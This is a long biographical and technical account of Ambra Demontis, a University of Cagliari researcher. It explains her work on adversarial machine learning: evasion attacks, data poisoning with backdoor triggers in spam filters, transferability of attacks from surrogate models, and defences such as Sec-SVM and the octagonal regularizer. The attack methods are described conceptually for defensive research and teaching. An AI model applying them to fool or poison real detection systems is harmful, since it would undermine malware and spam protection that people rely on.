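# Ambra Demontis: career and research in machine learning security

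## Education, posts and teaching at the University of Cagliari

Ambra Demontis is a computer scientist at the University of Cagliari, in Sardinia. She works on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. She received her doctorate from Cagliari in 2018 and was an assistant professor there by 2023. Nearly all her publications are co-authored, most of them with members of the university's Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRA Lab).

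### Attacks on a spam filter

A spam filter is enough to explain most of the vocabulary of the field. Its designers first choose some features of a message, here the presence or absence of certain words, so that each email becomes a list of ones and zeros, x. A linear filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b

A message that scores zero or more goes to the spam folder. Suppose "free" has a weight of 1.5, "winner" 1 and "meeting" −1, and the constant is −2. An email with "free" and "winner" then scores 0.5, so it narrowly counts as spam.

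The weights come from training on examples that people have already labelled. In her doctoral thesis, *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Demontis explains training with the support vector machine, a standard classifier. The training procedure looks for the weights that minimise

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the sum runs over all the training examples. The second term is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The email above has a loss of 0.5 even though the filter classifies it correctly, because this kind of loss also penalises correct answers with too thin a margin. The first term is regularization, a penalty on complexity (here, on large weights). It keeps the filter from fitting the accidents of its training mail and gives a smoother model. The constant C sets how much weight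 the errors carry against the penalty.

All this works well as long as later mail resembles the training mail. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. In an evasion attack, a spammer changes a message so that the trained filter misclassifies it. Adding the word "meeting" to the email above lowers the score to −0.5 and raises the loss to 1.5, and the advertisement reaches the inbox. Researchers call the changed message an adversarial example.

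The spammer can choose which word to add by using the input gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest, and the rate of that rise. For this email, the gradient is the list of weights with the signs reversed (+1 for "meeting", −1.5 for "free"). Deleting "free" would raise the loss more than adding "meeting" does, but it would also spoil the advertisement. Malware writers have a harder version of this problem, since the altered program must still run. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker changes the input slightly, computes the gradient again and makes another small change.

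Poisoning attacks happen earlier, during training. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which Demontis co-wrote, opens with a company that stops seeing a supplier's promotional emails. A competitor of the supplier has flooded the company with spam that contains the supplier's name. The spam filter, trained on this mail, now treats the name as a sign of spam and discards the real promotions too, although the competitor never altered them.

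An attacker with cruder aims could mislabel so much training mail that the filter fails for everyone, which is an attack on its availability. Attacks on integrity are harder to notice. The attacker may make the filter fail on only one chosen message, so that its accuracy on ordinary mail stays high and routine tests don't detect the attack. Or the attacker may plant a backdoor by adding spam that contains an odd string of characters, called the trigger, to the training set and labelling it "legitimate". The filter then lets through any spam that contains the trigger.

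An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their goal. In a white-box attack, the spammer knows the target filter's training data, features, learning algorithm, loss and learned weights, which Demontis calls perfect knowledge in her thesis. Few real spammers have this, but a black-box attacker, who has little or no such knowledge, can collect similar mail, train a substitute filter (a surrogate model), attack that, and send the result to the real filter. The attack's success depends on how well it transfers from the surrogate to the real filter. Demontis and seven co-authors studied this transferability in a 2019 paper.

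### Degrees and doctoral training

Ambra Demontis received her master's degree in computer science, with honours, from the University of Cagliari in 2014 and her doctorate in electronic engineering and computer science there in 2018, according to a short biography on the university's PRA Lab website (*Ambra Demontis*, 2023). She defended her thesis in March of that year. Her advisers were Fabio Roli, who also coordinated the doctoral programme, and Battista Biggio. The regional government of Sardinia paid for her scholarship under a European Social Fund programme.

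The thesis contains a framework for comparing the security of classifiers, a poisoning attack that also works on neural networks, and defences that she tested on Android malware detection and robot vision. In the acknowledgements, Demontis credits Biggio with close day-to-day supervision, including on how to present research and write reusable code. She also thanks Giorgio Fumera, another Cagliari professor, for explaining teaching techniques to her. She was also an officer of the university's student branch of the IEEE, an international engineering association.

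During the doctorate she also did an internship with Gavin Brown at his university, and she thanks the members of his research group, MLO, by name. Brown had already worked with the lab, publishing a paper with Biggio, Fumera and Roli in 2015 on the poisoning of feature selection, the step at which a system picks which features to use. In 2017 he, Demontis and four others co-authored the study of robot vision that became part of her thesis.

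The next firm date for Demontis's employment after March 2018 is May 2023. *AI Security and Safety*, a paper she wrote with Pintor and other colleagues for a national conference on artificial intelligence in Pisa that month, describes the lab's security research and lists her as an assistant professor. Between those dates she published steadily with the same group, including work on defences that reject suspicious inputs (2020), ways to poison linear classifiers with less computation (2021) and the security of reinforcement learning (2022).

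### The PRA Lab and its partners

The laboratory dates from 1996 and first specialised in multiple classifier systems, which combine the outputs of several models, before later taking up security. *Cybersecurity and AI* (Pintor, Orrù and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper from the same conference, covers the whole lab, including its work on fingerprint and face recognition, deepfake detection and malware. It lists one full professor, four associate professors, five assistant professors (Demontis among them) and more than ten postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, under Roli as director. Since 2009 the lab has also organised an international competition for systems that detect fake fingerprints.

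The group that works on machine learning security was much smaller. Demontis and colleagues counted nine members in 2023: Roli, Biggio as associate professor, three assistant professors (Demontis, Luca Demetrio and Maura Pintor), the collaborator Angelo Sotgiu and three doctoral students. The whole lab ran more than 25 projects between 2012 and 2020, worth about 3 million euros in total, half of it from the European Commission. By 2023 the lab belonged to ELSA, a European network on secure and safe AI with 7 million euros of EU funding, and was about to start Sec4AI4Sec, a project on testing and protecting the AI components of security software.

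The lab's members say they were the first to demonstrate gradient-based evasion and poisoning attacks. In 2012 Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed how to poison support vector machines, and in 2013 Biggio, Roli and six others published an evasion attack on support vector machines and neural networks. Demontis is an author of neither paper, and both came out before she had finished her master's degree. The claim of priority is the lab's own, although the International Conference on Machine Learning recognised the 2012 paper's importance with a Test of Time Award in 2022. The claim is also fairly narrow, because Nelson and others had already described the poisoning of spam filters in 2008, as Cinà and colleagues note. The Cagliari work introduced a new method, in which the attacker treats the attack as an optimisation problem and follows a gradient to the most damaging change.

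In 2015 some of the lab's members founded a company, Pluribus One, which sells AI-based security products such as protection for web services. Biggio's professional web page, *Battista Biggio*, lists him as co-founder and research and development manager. Demetrio worked with the company while he was a postdoctoral researcher at the PRA Lab in 2021 and 2022.

The ties to the University of Genoa are closer. In the 2023 papers, Roli, who directs the Cagliari lab, and Demetrio both give Genoa as their affiliation. The two universities also have a joint venture, sAIfer Lab. Its *Secure AI for Cybersecurity* presents the venture as the work of the PRA Lab and Genoa's SmartLab. Its *Theoretical Foundations* lists Roli as one of three directors; Biggio, Demetrio, Fumera and Antonio Emanuele Cinà as research directors; and Demontis, Pintor and Sotgiu among the faculty.

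### Collaborators

Biggio and Roli are her most frequent co-authors. Biggio received his doctorate from Cagliari in 2010 and has been a full professor there since 2024. He had studied attacks on spam filters and malware detectors for years before Demontis started her doctorate, and much of her work builds on the 2012 and 2013 papers.

Several of Demontis's other regular co-authors finished their doctorates after she did. Demetrio completed his thesis, on evasion attacks against security detectors, in 2021, according to sAIfer Lab's *Luca Demetrio*. Pintor received her doctorate from Cagliari in 2022, according to *About Maura Pintor*, for work on how to debug and improve tests of robustness, meaning how well a model keeps its accuracy under attack. Sotgiu followed in February 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Cagliari too, according to sAIfer Lab's *Angelo Sotgiu*. Giorgio Piras,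 one of the doctoral students in the 2023 group, received his doctorate in January 2025. That year he, Demontis and others published a survey of adversarial pruning, the attempt to make neural networks smaller without making them easier to attack.

Her work on poisoning has close ties to Ca' Foscari University of Venice. In *Antonio Emanuele Cinà (Cv)*, Cinà lists a 2023 doctorate from Ca' Foscari, on malicious manipulation of training data, and a post at Genoa from June of that year. Marcello Pelillo of Ca' Foscari and Kathrin Grosse, whose affiliation in the 2022 article is the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, have written with both Demontis and Cinà.

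Demontis's co-authors outside Cagliari vary by research topic. Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck joined the study of Android malware. Luis Muñoz-González was first author of the 2017 paper on poisoning neural networks, which Emil Lupu also co-wrote. Matthew Jagielski, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru worked on the transferability paper. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote a 2022 paper, with Pintor as first author, on how to tell when a test of robustness has failed.

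### Teaching and professional service

In the academic year 2024-25 Demontis was a teaching assistant for Biggio's course Machine Learning Security. The University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning Security* (2024) lists Pintor and Sotgiu as the other assistants. The course began on 1 October 2024 and had five hours of lectures a week. It was open to students on Cagliari's master's degree in computer engineering, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence and to doctoral students from two programmes, one of them Italy's national doctorate in AI.

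The syllabus begins with threat modelling, which means stating what an attacker wants, knows and can change. It then covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, along with defences. Students also learn to build models in Python and test them on benchmark data. Demetrio gave a guest lecture on Windows malware. The reading list, in the University of Cagliari's online repository for the course, includes the lab's papers from 2012 and 2013 and work by other groups showing that some defences were weaker than their inventors believed.

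Demontis co-chaired AISec, the Association for Computing Machinery's workshop on artificial intelligence and security, from 2019 to 2022. As of June 2023, the University of Cagliari listed her as an associate editor of *Pattern Recognition* and the *International Journal of Machine Learning and Cybernetics*, and as a past area chair and track chair of the International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR). Area and track chairs oversee the reviewing of papers in one part of a conference's programme.

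At that time she also chaired Technical Committee 1 of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), the committee for statistical pattern recognition. Biggio had chaired it from 2018 to 2021.

She has also sat on hiring committees at Cagliari. In December 2025 she was one of three members of a committee that filled a research contract in the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering, according to the University of Cagliari's *Relazione finale* (2025), the committee's final report. She was secretary of another committee, which met four times between 15 June and 16 July 2026 to choose a postdoctoral researcher for the same department, according to the University of Cagliari's *Relazione finale* (2026).

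### Present post

The lab biography gives her title as "Assistant Professor (RTDa)". An RTDa, or type A fixed-term researcher, is employed on a three-year contract under article 24 of Italy's 2010 university law, as the University of Parma's *Relazione finale* (2023) sets out for a post in the same discipline. The position is an early-career one and does not by itself lead to a permanent job. The next step is a post as a tenure-track researcher. In 2024 Cagliari reserved one such post in Demontis's department for people with at least a year as a type A researcher or three years on research grants, as the University of Cagliari's *Approvazione atti selezione pubblica* (2024) shows.

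She may no longer hold the RTDa post, although the biography suggests she does. The page still gave that title in August 2026, but the university had last edited it on 27 June 2023, so it is good evidence only for 2023. A three-year contract already running in May 2023 would have ended by May 2026 unless the university extended it.

The other listings are consistent with a fixed-term post but do not specify its type. An undated University of Cagliari staff list gives her title only as "Ricercatore a tempo determinato" (fixed-term researcher). sAIfer Lab lists her as an assistant professor and Biggio as a full professor, so that list dates from 2024 or later. The committee report of July 2026 is the most recent record of her at Cagliari, but it does not state her post and refers to her as both "Dott.ssa" and "prof.ssa". Her latest documented title is therefore assistant professor, and the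 July report makes it likely that she was still working at the university in the summer of 2026.

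## Doctoral research on sparse classifiers, malware detection and robot vision

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences against evasion and poisoning, but most of them needed too much computation for a phone or a robot. Some treated training as a game between the classifier and a simulated attacker, which took far more time and memory than ordinary training. In her thesis, Demontis adds that it was often unclear which attacks a given defence should stop.

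It was also hard to tell which of two defences was better. The usual test of an image classifier looked for a tiny change to an image that caused an error, and the classifier failed if people couldn't see the change. Demontis objects that nobody had a way to measure what people would notice, and that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. She instead limits how much the attacker can change the image, measures the classifier's accuracy, and then raises the limit step by step, which makes it easy to compare classifiers at the same limits.

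Small devices often run sparse models, which rely on few features or few training examples. Such models need less memory and computing time, and people can more easily see the reasons for their decisions. As far as Demontis knew, no one had asked whether sparsity also made these models easier to attack.

### Sparse weights and the attacker's limit

Whether sparsity is a weakness in a linear classifier depends on what the attacker can do. For example, suppose one classifier has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and another has weights (1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker who lowers the first feature by 1 takes 4 points off the sparse classifier's score but only 1 point off the other's. An attacker who lowers all four features by 0.25 takes 1 point off each score.

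A spammer usually wants to change as few words as possible, which Demontis calls a sparse attack. Someone who tampers with a photograph may prefer to change many pixels slightly, which is a dense attack. The formula for the largest possible fall in the score depends on the kind of limit placed on the attacker, and the best regularizer keeps that fall small. The table uses a limit of 1 in each case and ignores the signs of the weights.

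| What the limit restricts | Worst fall in the score | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | What to penalise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change, summed over all features | Limit × largest weight | 4 | 1 | The largest weight (infinity norm) |
| Straight-line distance from the original | Limit × length of the weight vector | 4 | 2 | The length (as in a standard support vector machine) |
| Change to each single feature | Limit × sum of the weights | 4 | 4 | The sum (1-norm), which produces sparse weights |

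The theory behind this comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who proved in 2009 that, under mild conditions, training a support vector machine (SVM) to withstand the worst noise of a given kind is equivalent to ordinary training with a matching regularizer. Demontis treats the attacker's changes as that noise. Biggio, Fumera, Roli and others had already recommended evenly spread weights on intuitive grounds. The theorem shows that they were right when the attacker has to limit the total amount of change.

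Unfortunately, a penalty on the largest weight leaves almost no weight at zero, so the classifier loses the efficiency that made sparsity attractive. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2016), in *On security and sparsity of linear classifiers for adversarial settings*, proposed a compromise, the octagonal regularizer:

(1 − ρ) Σ|wⱼ| + ρ max|wⱼ|

The sum pushes weights towards zero and the maximum evens them out. The designer sets ρ between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the classifier more secure but less sparse. With ρ at 0.5, the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) have a penalty of 4 and the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) have a penalty of 2.5. The name refers to the octagon formed by all pairs of weights with the same penalty in a classifier with two weights.

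The group compared five SVMs that differed only in their regularizer. They tested them on detecting malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords and on filtering spam by the presence or absence of 200 words. For each task, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples and trained on half of them. They then attacked the malicious examples in the other half with full knowledge of the classifier, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The infinity-norm SVM withstood the attacks best on both tasks.

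On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM was a compromise between security and sparsity. It was more secure than the standard SVM, and 69% of its weights were zero, compared with none for the standard and infinity-norm SVMs and 91% for the 1-norm SVM. On spam, only 12% of its weights were zero, partly because the researchers counted evenness twice as much as sparsity when choosing the settings. The spam test is therefore weak evidence of how much sparsity a designer can keep.

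In one example, an attacker tried to get a handwritten 9 classified as an 8, and which SVMs resisted depended on how the attacker's changes were limited. Under a sparse attack, only the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs still classified the image as a 9. Under a dense attack, those two failed, while the standard SVM and the elastic-net SVM (which mixes the 1-norm with the standard penalty) classified it correctly. The example is a single image, but it agrees with the theory that no regularizer is best against every attacker.

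### Android malware

Drebin, which Arp, Rieck and others introduced in 2014, is a malware detector light enough to run on a phone. It inspects an app's code and its manifest (a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests) without running the app. It records which features are present, such as a particular web address or permission to send text messages, and a linear SVM adds up their weights.

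In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) kept the detector and changed only its training. Their Sec-SVM solves the same minimisation problem as the standard SVM, except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper bound. Tight bounds have much the same effect as a penalty on the largest weight, because they prevent the classifier from relying on a few informative features. The bounds can also differ between features, so a designer could allow more weight on those that are hard to fake, although the tests used the same pair of bounds for all features.

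The data consisted of 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs the group trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, and compared detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Without an attack, an older defence that averages many SVMs detected the most malware, just over 96%. The standard SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less.

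Under a white-box attack, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, though the ratio is 7.5. The difference comes from the classifiers' weights. In the worst case, a single change could lower the standard SVM's score by about 2.5 on average, and Sec-SVM's by only 0.5.

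These simulated attacks changed the list of features, not the apps themselves. The group argues that more changes make it harder to keep malware working, so having to make fifteen may be a bigger obstacle than it looks. They also tested real apps that a commercial tool had scrambled to hide their code. No classifier's detection rate fell below 90%, but this was a much weaker threat because the tool was not aimed at Drebin.

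Sec-SVM's better weights don't help Drebin detect code that an app downloads or decrypts later, because Drebin never runs the app. With enough changes, an attacker can also give a malicious app almost the same features as a harmless one, and then no classifier that uses those features can separate them. Demontis and colleagues concede that even Sec-SVM may not perform well enough against an attacker who knows the system well. They suggest frequent retraining and more varied training data, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Sec-SVM also gives up sparsity for security, since it relies on many features, some of them redundant.

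### The iCub robot

The robot study dealt with the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. A deep neural network, trained beforehand on a large image collection, turns each camera image into 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to decide which object the robot is looking at. When the teacher corrects a mistake, the robot updates only the classifier, because retraining the whole network would take too much power.

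Lead author Marco Melis, Demontis and colleagues describe their 2017 paper, *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, as the first to show that adversarial examples also affect robot vision based on deep learning. Their defence again changes only the last stage, using an SVM whose score for each class falls with distance from the training examples. The system picks the class with the highest score, as usual, but if that score is not positive, it rejects the image as a likely attack or an unknown object.

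The security test used 2,800 training images and 2,800 test images of 28 objects, and a smaller version used 700 of each for seven objects. As the attacker was allowed to change the images more, accuracy fell at a similar rate for two ordinary SVMs and, in most cases, more slowly for an SVM that could reject images. When only small changes were allowed, the rejecting classifier's accuracy rose. Demontis explains in the thesis that this is likely because slightly altered images land far from all the training data, where the classifier can spot them. Larger changes move images into the middle of another class, where they look just like its ordinary members. A stricter rejection threshold improved security further but also rejected more genuine images.

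The group then traced the underlying problem to the deep network. They altered each training image by the same distance in two ways, once at random and once in the direction an attacker would choose. Random changes moved the network's output by 0.022 on average, and the attacker's changes moved it by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. Improving the last stage can't fix this sensitivity in the network. Demontis concludes that using an existing network as a ready-made source of features may be risky, and that training would have to make the network itself more stable.

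The experiments altered digital images. One confined the changes to the label on a detergent bottle to simulate a sticker, but Melis and colleagues list making real-world adversarial examples among the limitations of their work.

### Poisoning neural networks

An attacker who poisons training data has to predict how changing one example will affect the trained model. This makes poisoning harder to compute than evasion, because the search for the most damaging training data includes a second search for the weights the model will learn from it. Earlier methods relied on equations that hold only once training has reached an exact optimum, which is rarely practical for large neural networks. Their computing time also grew with the cube of the number of weights, which ruled out using them on such networks.

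The back-gradient method, from the 2017 paper led by Muñoz-González, works with training that stops early. It runs the learning procedure for a fixed number of steps, then retraces them, adding up the influence of the poisoned example at each step. It recomputes the earlier weights on the way back instead of storing them all. The idea came from research on tuning the settings of learning algorithms. The method extends poisoning to any model trained by following gradients, including neural networks with many classes.

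In tests on spam and ransomware, the models had only 100 clean training examples. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the training data, the error on spam rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the data nearly doubled the error of a linear classifier. An attack meant to make it read 8s as 3s poisoned less than 4% of the data and raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

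The paper showed how to compute such an attack on a deep network, but ten poisoned examples among 1,000 had no significant effect on a network with more than 450,000 weights. The same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. In the thesis, Demontis leaves open whether the method threatens deep networks. They usually learn from so much data that an attacker might need an impractical number of poisoned examples, and they may have enough capacity to memorise the poisoned examples without changing their other decisions.

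The thesis also proposes a defence against attackers who can change only the labels of training examples, as users of a spam filter can when they report mail. A standard SVM is sparse in its training examples. It bases its decisions on a subset of them, the support vectors, so a few well-chosen false labels can do a lot of damage. The infinity-norm SVM, which Demontis presented in 2017 with Biggio, Fumera, Giorgio Giacinto and Roli, applies the remedy for linear weights to examples by penalising the largest influence that any one of them has.

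In a small artificial problem, an attacker flipped 18 of the 60 training labels. Error rose from 3% to 60% for the standard SVM and from 3% to 15% for the infinity-norm SVM. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the standard SVM ran with a much weaker penalty on complexity. A fairer test on about 17,000 PDF files used several penalty strengths for every method. The infinity-norm SVM reached the highest accuracy under the stronger of two label-flipping attacks, but an older variant that also spreads influence over all the examples did well when the penalty was strong.

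### Limits and related work

In her final chapter, Demontis says that her way of testing security can take a lot of computation. It also needs a gradient, so for classifiers without one, such as decision trees, the tester must find a surrogate that imitates them well. She expects regularization to make attacks harder, but doesn't think it can prevent gross errors in which a classifier mistakes an object for something completely different. She suggests that the algorithm would probably need some information about how objects are built or which classes resemble each other to prevent such errors.

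She also doubted that attacks on vision systems were a practical danger at the time. Criminals make money by getting malware past a detector, but she saw little profit in fooling an object recogniser, and humans still supervised the self-driving cars of early 2018. She thought the main reason to study attacks on such systems was to learn how they work and when they fail.

Researchers outside Cagliari soon found a case in which sparsity helps the defender. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who may change every feature, but each only slightly. They exploited sparsity in the data rather than in the classifier's weights. Natural images can be represented so that most components are close to zero, and a filter in front of the classifier can discard those components. *Robust Adversarial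 Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, from later in 2018, contains a proof that for linear classifiers such a filter very probably cuts the attack's effect to roughly K/N, where K of the N components carry the signal, so if 5% of the components matter, about 5% of the effect remains. These results don't test the octagonal regularizer or Sec-SVM, but they fit the theory behind both, in which the value of sparsity depends on how the attacker's changes are limited.

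## Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis's doctoral experiments mostly assumed an attacker who knew the target model. Companies that offer malware detection or other machine learning services usually keep their models secret, so a real attacker has to develop the attack on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) set out to explain when such attacks also work on the target. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2019. Five of the eight authors worked at Cagliari (Biggio and Roli also at Pluribus One) and three at Northeastern University in Boston.

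Researchers already knew that evasion attacks transfer, even between different kinds of model. Some had noticed that models which share adversarial examples tend to have similar gradients, but nobody had a good explanation. There was little evidence on whether poisoning attacks on availability transfer, beyond a few preliminary tests in the 2017 paper on poisoning neural networks. *On the Intriguing Connections of Regularization, Input Gradients and Transferability* (2018), a preprint by Demontis, Melis and six colleagues, had linked transfer to the size and direction of gradients. The conference paper, by the same eight people, added a third measure and an experiment on faces.

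### From the surrogate's gradient to the target's loss

The attacker in the paper knows which features the target uses, but not its training data, its type or its weights. Given an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ̂, no larger than a limit ε, that raises the surrogate's loss the most. The attacker uses the whole limit and doesn't stop at the first error, because an input that the surrogate gets badly wrong is more likely to fool another model too. Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target's loss on the changed input:

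T = ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w),

where w stands for the target's weights.

To get an explanation out of this definition, they assume that the change is small enough to treat the loss as a straight slope. The target's loss then rises by δ̂·g, where g is the target's input gradient. The attacker doesn't know g and has only the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance from the original input, the attacker's best choice is to move a distance ε in the direction of ĝ. The target's loss then rises by

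ε (ĝ·g) / |ĝ| = ε × |g| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length |g| is the paper's first measure, S, the size of the target's input gradient. The cosine is R, the gradient alignment.

Suppose that ε is 1 and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A white-box attacker moves along (3, 4) and raises the loss by 5. An attacker whose surrogate has the gradient (4, 3) moves by (0.8, 0.6), and the target's loss rises by 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. R is 0.96, so this attack raises the loss 96% as much as the white-box attack. With a surrogate gradient of (4, −3), the rise is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the attack does nothing to the target even if it fools the surrogate completely.

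Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters here, so (40, 30) would serve the attacker as well as (4, 3). S depends only on the target, so the attacker can't change it, but the target's designer can reduce it through stronger regularization, which makes the gradients smaller. S measures the gradient differently for other kinds of limit. If the limit is on the total change, for example, S is the largest component of the target's gradient, just as the largest weight sets the worst case for a linear classifier.

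The third measure, V, doesn't come out of this formula. An attacker trains the surrogate on one particular sample of data, and another sample of the same kind would have given a somewhat different model. If the loss at the attacked input changes a lot from one sample to the next, the weak spot that the attacker found may be an accident of the surrogate's training data. V is the variance of the surrogate's loss at that input across training sets:

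V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

If surrogate models trained on three different datasets have losses of 1, 2 and 3 at the same input, V, the variance of those losses, is about 0.67. If all three have a loss of 2, V is zero. Demontis and colleagues expected attacks crafted on surrogates with a low V to transfer better.

### The same argument for poisoning

Poisoning makes the retrained model err on clean data, so the paper replaces the loss on one changed input with the loss on a clean validation set. The attacker takes an ordinary example, flips its label and adds it to the training data, then changes its features in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest.

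The poisoning gradient has two parts: how the learned weights shift as the poisoned example moves, and how the validation loss responds to that shift. The group computed the first part with older equations that assume an exact optimum, which suit the simple classifiers they poisoned. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. An attacker who follows the surrogate's poisoning gradient does a share R of the damage a white-box attack would do, and S now measures how sensitive the target's validation loss is to the poisoned example.

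### Experiments on digits, malware and faces

For each type of model, the group trained a complex version with weak regularization and a simple version with strong regularization. The types were linear SVMs, RBF SVMs (which have curved boundaries), logistic and ridge classifiers (both also linear), and small neural networks. Random forests, in which many decision trees vote, served only as targets because they have no gradient to follow. This gave ten surrogates and twelve targets for evasion.

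One evasion task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. In each of ten repetitions, the group trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, and tested on 1,000. The attacker never queried the target. The other task used the Drebin collection of Android apps, with 30,000 apps for training and 66,944 for testing. The attacker added up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but removed no features, to avoid breaking the malware.

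Simpler models were harder to attack. When an attacker with full knowledge could move each digit image by a distance of 1 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), the complex linear SVM misclassified 96% of the images and the simple one 19%. The difference was smaller for ridge classifiers, whose error rates were 100% and 83%, so a simple model isn't necessarily safe. In their conference slides, Demontis and colleagues give the example of an RBF SVM whose average gradient size was 0.16 in the complex version and 0.08 in the simple one.

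Simpler models were also better surrogates for evasion. At a distance of 2, attacks made on the simple linear SVM caused an average error of 69% across the twelve targets, compared with 22% for attacks made on the complex one. When the simple SVM was trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data, the average error was still 64%. An attacker with a modest sample of similar data could therefore cause many errors without access to the target.

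The group checked both findings with binomial tests that compared the simple and complex versions of each model type. With only ten repetitions, a difference had to go the same way at least nine times to be significant at the usual 5% level. Every evasion comparison met this threshold, on both digits and malware.

On digits, random forests misclassified about half of the images at a distance of only 1, although their error on unmodified images was 2%. The researchers found one tree that checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 and, if so, classified the image as an 8. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The training algorithm picks its thresholds from values in the data, so for a pixel that is nearly always black in one class, the threshold can be very close to black. An attack that changes almost every pixel slightly will probably cross some such threshold on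 every path through a tree. On Android malware, the attacker could change only a few features, and the forests were much more robust.

For poisoning, the group used 500 training images of digits, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, again with ten random splits. Poisoned examples made up as much as 20% of the training set. Simpler target models again resisted the attacks better. At 20%, white-box poisoning raised the error of the complex linear SVM from 4% to 34% and that of the simple one from 4% to 9%.

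The best surrogate for poisoning, however, was usually one with about the same regularization as the target. Poisoned examples made on a complex RBF SVM raised the error of another complex RBF SVM to 42%, while examples made on a simple one raised it only to 10%. When the target was a simple RBF SVM, the error was 13% with the simple surrogate and 4% with the complex one. Simple logistic and ridge surrogates were exceptions, working well against both simple and complex linear classifiers. Demontis and colleagues explain that, for most models, the loss a poisoner tries to raise varies little between training sets, so a low V helps little and alignment matters more. For the SVMs, attacks made on the surrogates with higher V even transferred better.

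Some transferred poisoning examples did more harm than the white-box attack. The simple linear SVM had an error of 9% under direct attack, but 26% with examples made on a simple logistic classifier. This can happen because following a gradient doesn't guarantee finding the worst poisoned example, and a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to a more harmful one. Random forests and neural networks, which the group tested only as targets for poisoning, were fairly resistant, perhaps because they can memorise odd examples.

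The face experiment was smaller. The classifiers had to recognise one person among six, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. The group found no significant difference between simple and complex surrogates for any of the four model types, and they suspect the training sets were too small. The effect of simplicity on the targets was also less consistent, as the difference wasn't significant for logistic classifiers.

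The group also tested whether R is associated with successful transfer. They correlated it with the similarity between the changes computed on the surrogate and on the target, and with the error under the transferred attack divided by the error under the white-box attack.

| Experiment | Correlation of R with similarity of the two changes | Correlation of R with the error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
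| Evasion, Android malware | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoning, digits | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning, faces | 0.45 | 0.31 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but they vary widely in strength. A correlation of 0.91 means that R accounts for about 83% of the variation in the error ratio, and a correlation of 0.31 means about 10%. Gradient alignment therefore explains only a small part of the result for poisoning.

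### Limits of the argument

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input, which is accurate for small changes and for smooth models. The experiments used much larger changes, up to a distance of 5 on digits, at which many of the attacks succeeded almost every time. In a large neural network, the gradient can change direction over a short distance, so the gradient at the original input may be a poor guide to where a long attack ends up.

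Comparisons of complexity hold only within one type of model. The complex logistic classifier had the largest input gradients on the digits but wasn't the most vulnerable model. The results therefore support regularizing a given SVM more strongly, but they aren't a basis for choosing between an SVM and a neural network.

R also has the practical drawback that computing it requires the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. It explains why an attack transferred, and a defender can use it to compare possible surrogates without running any attacks, but the attacker has to rely on rules of thumb about regularization.

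Finally, the models were small, and every task had only two classes. The neural networks for the digit evasion test had two hidden layers of 50 units each. This matters because an explanation of transfer can fail on other networks. Ian Goodfellow and others suggested in 2015 that adversarial changes transfer because they line up with the models' weights. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts that later work found this didn't hold for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

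### Later tests on large networks

Later work supports the role of gradient alignment. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared gradients across 1,000 ImageNet images. Some networks had ordinary training, and others were made more robust by adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. The robust targets' gradients aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the two robust networks had very different designs.

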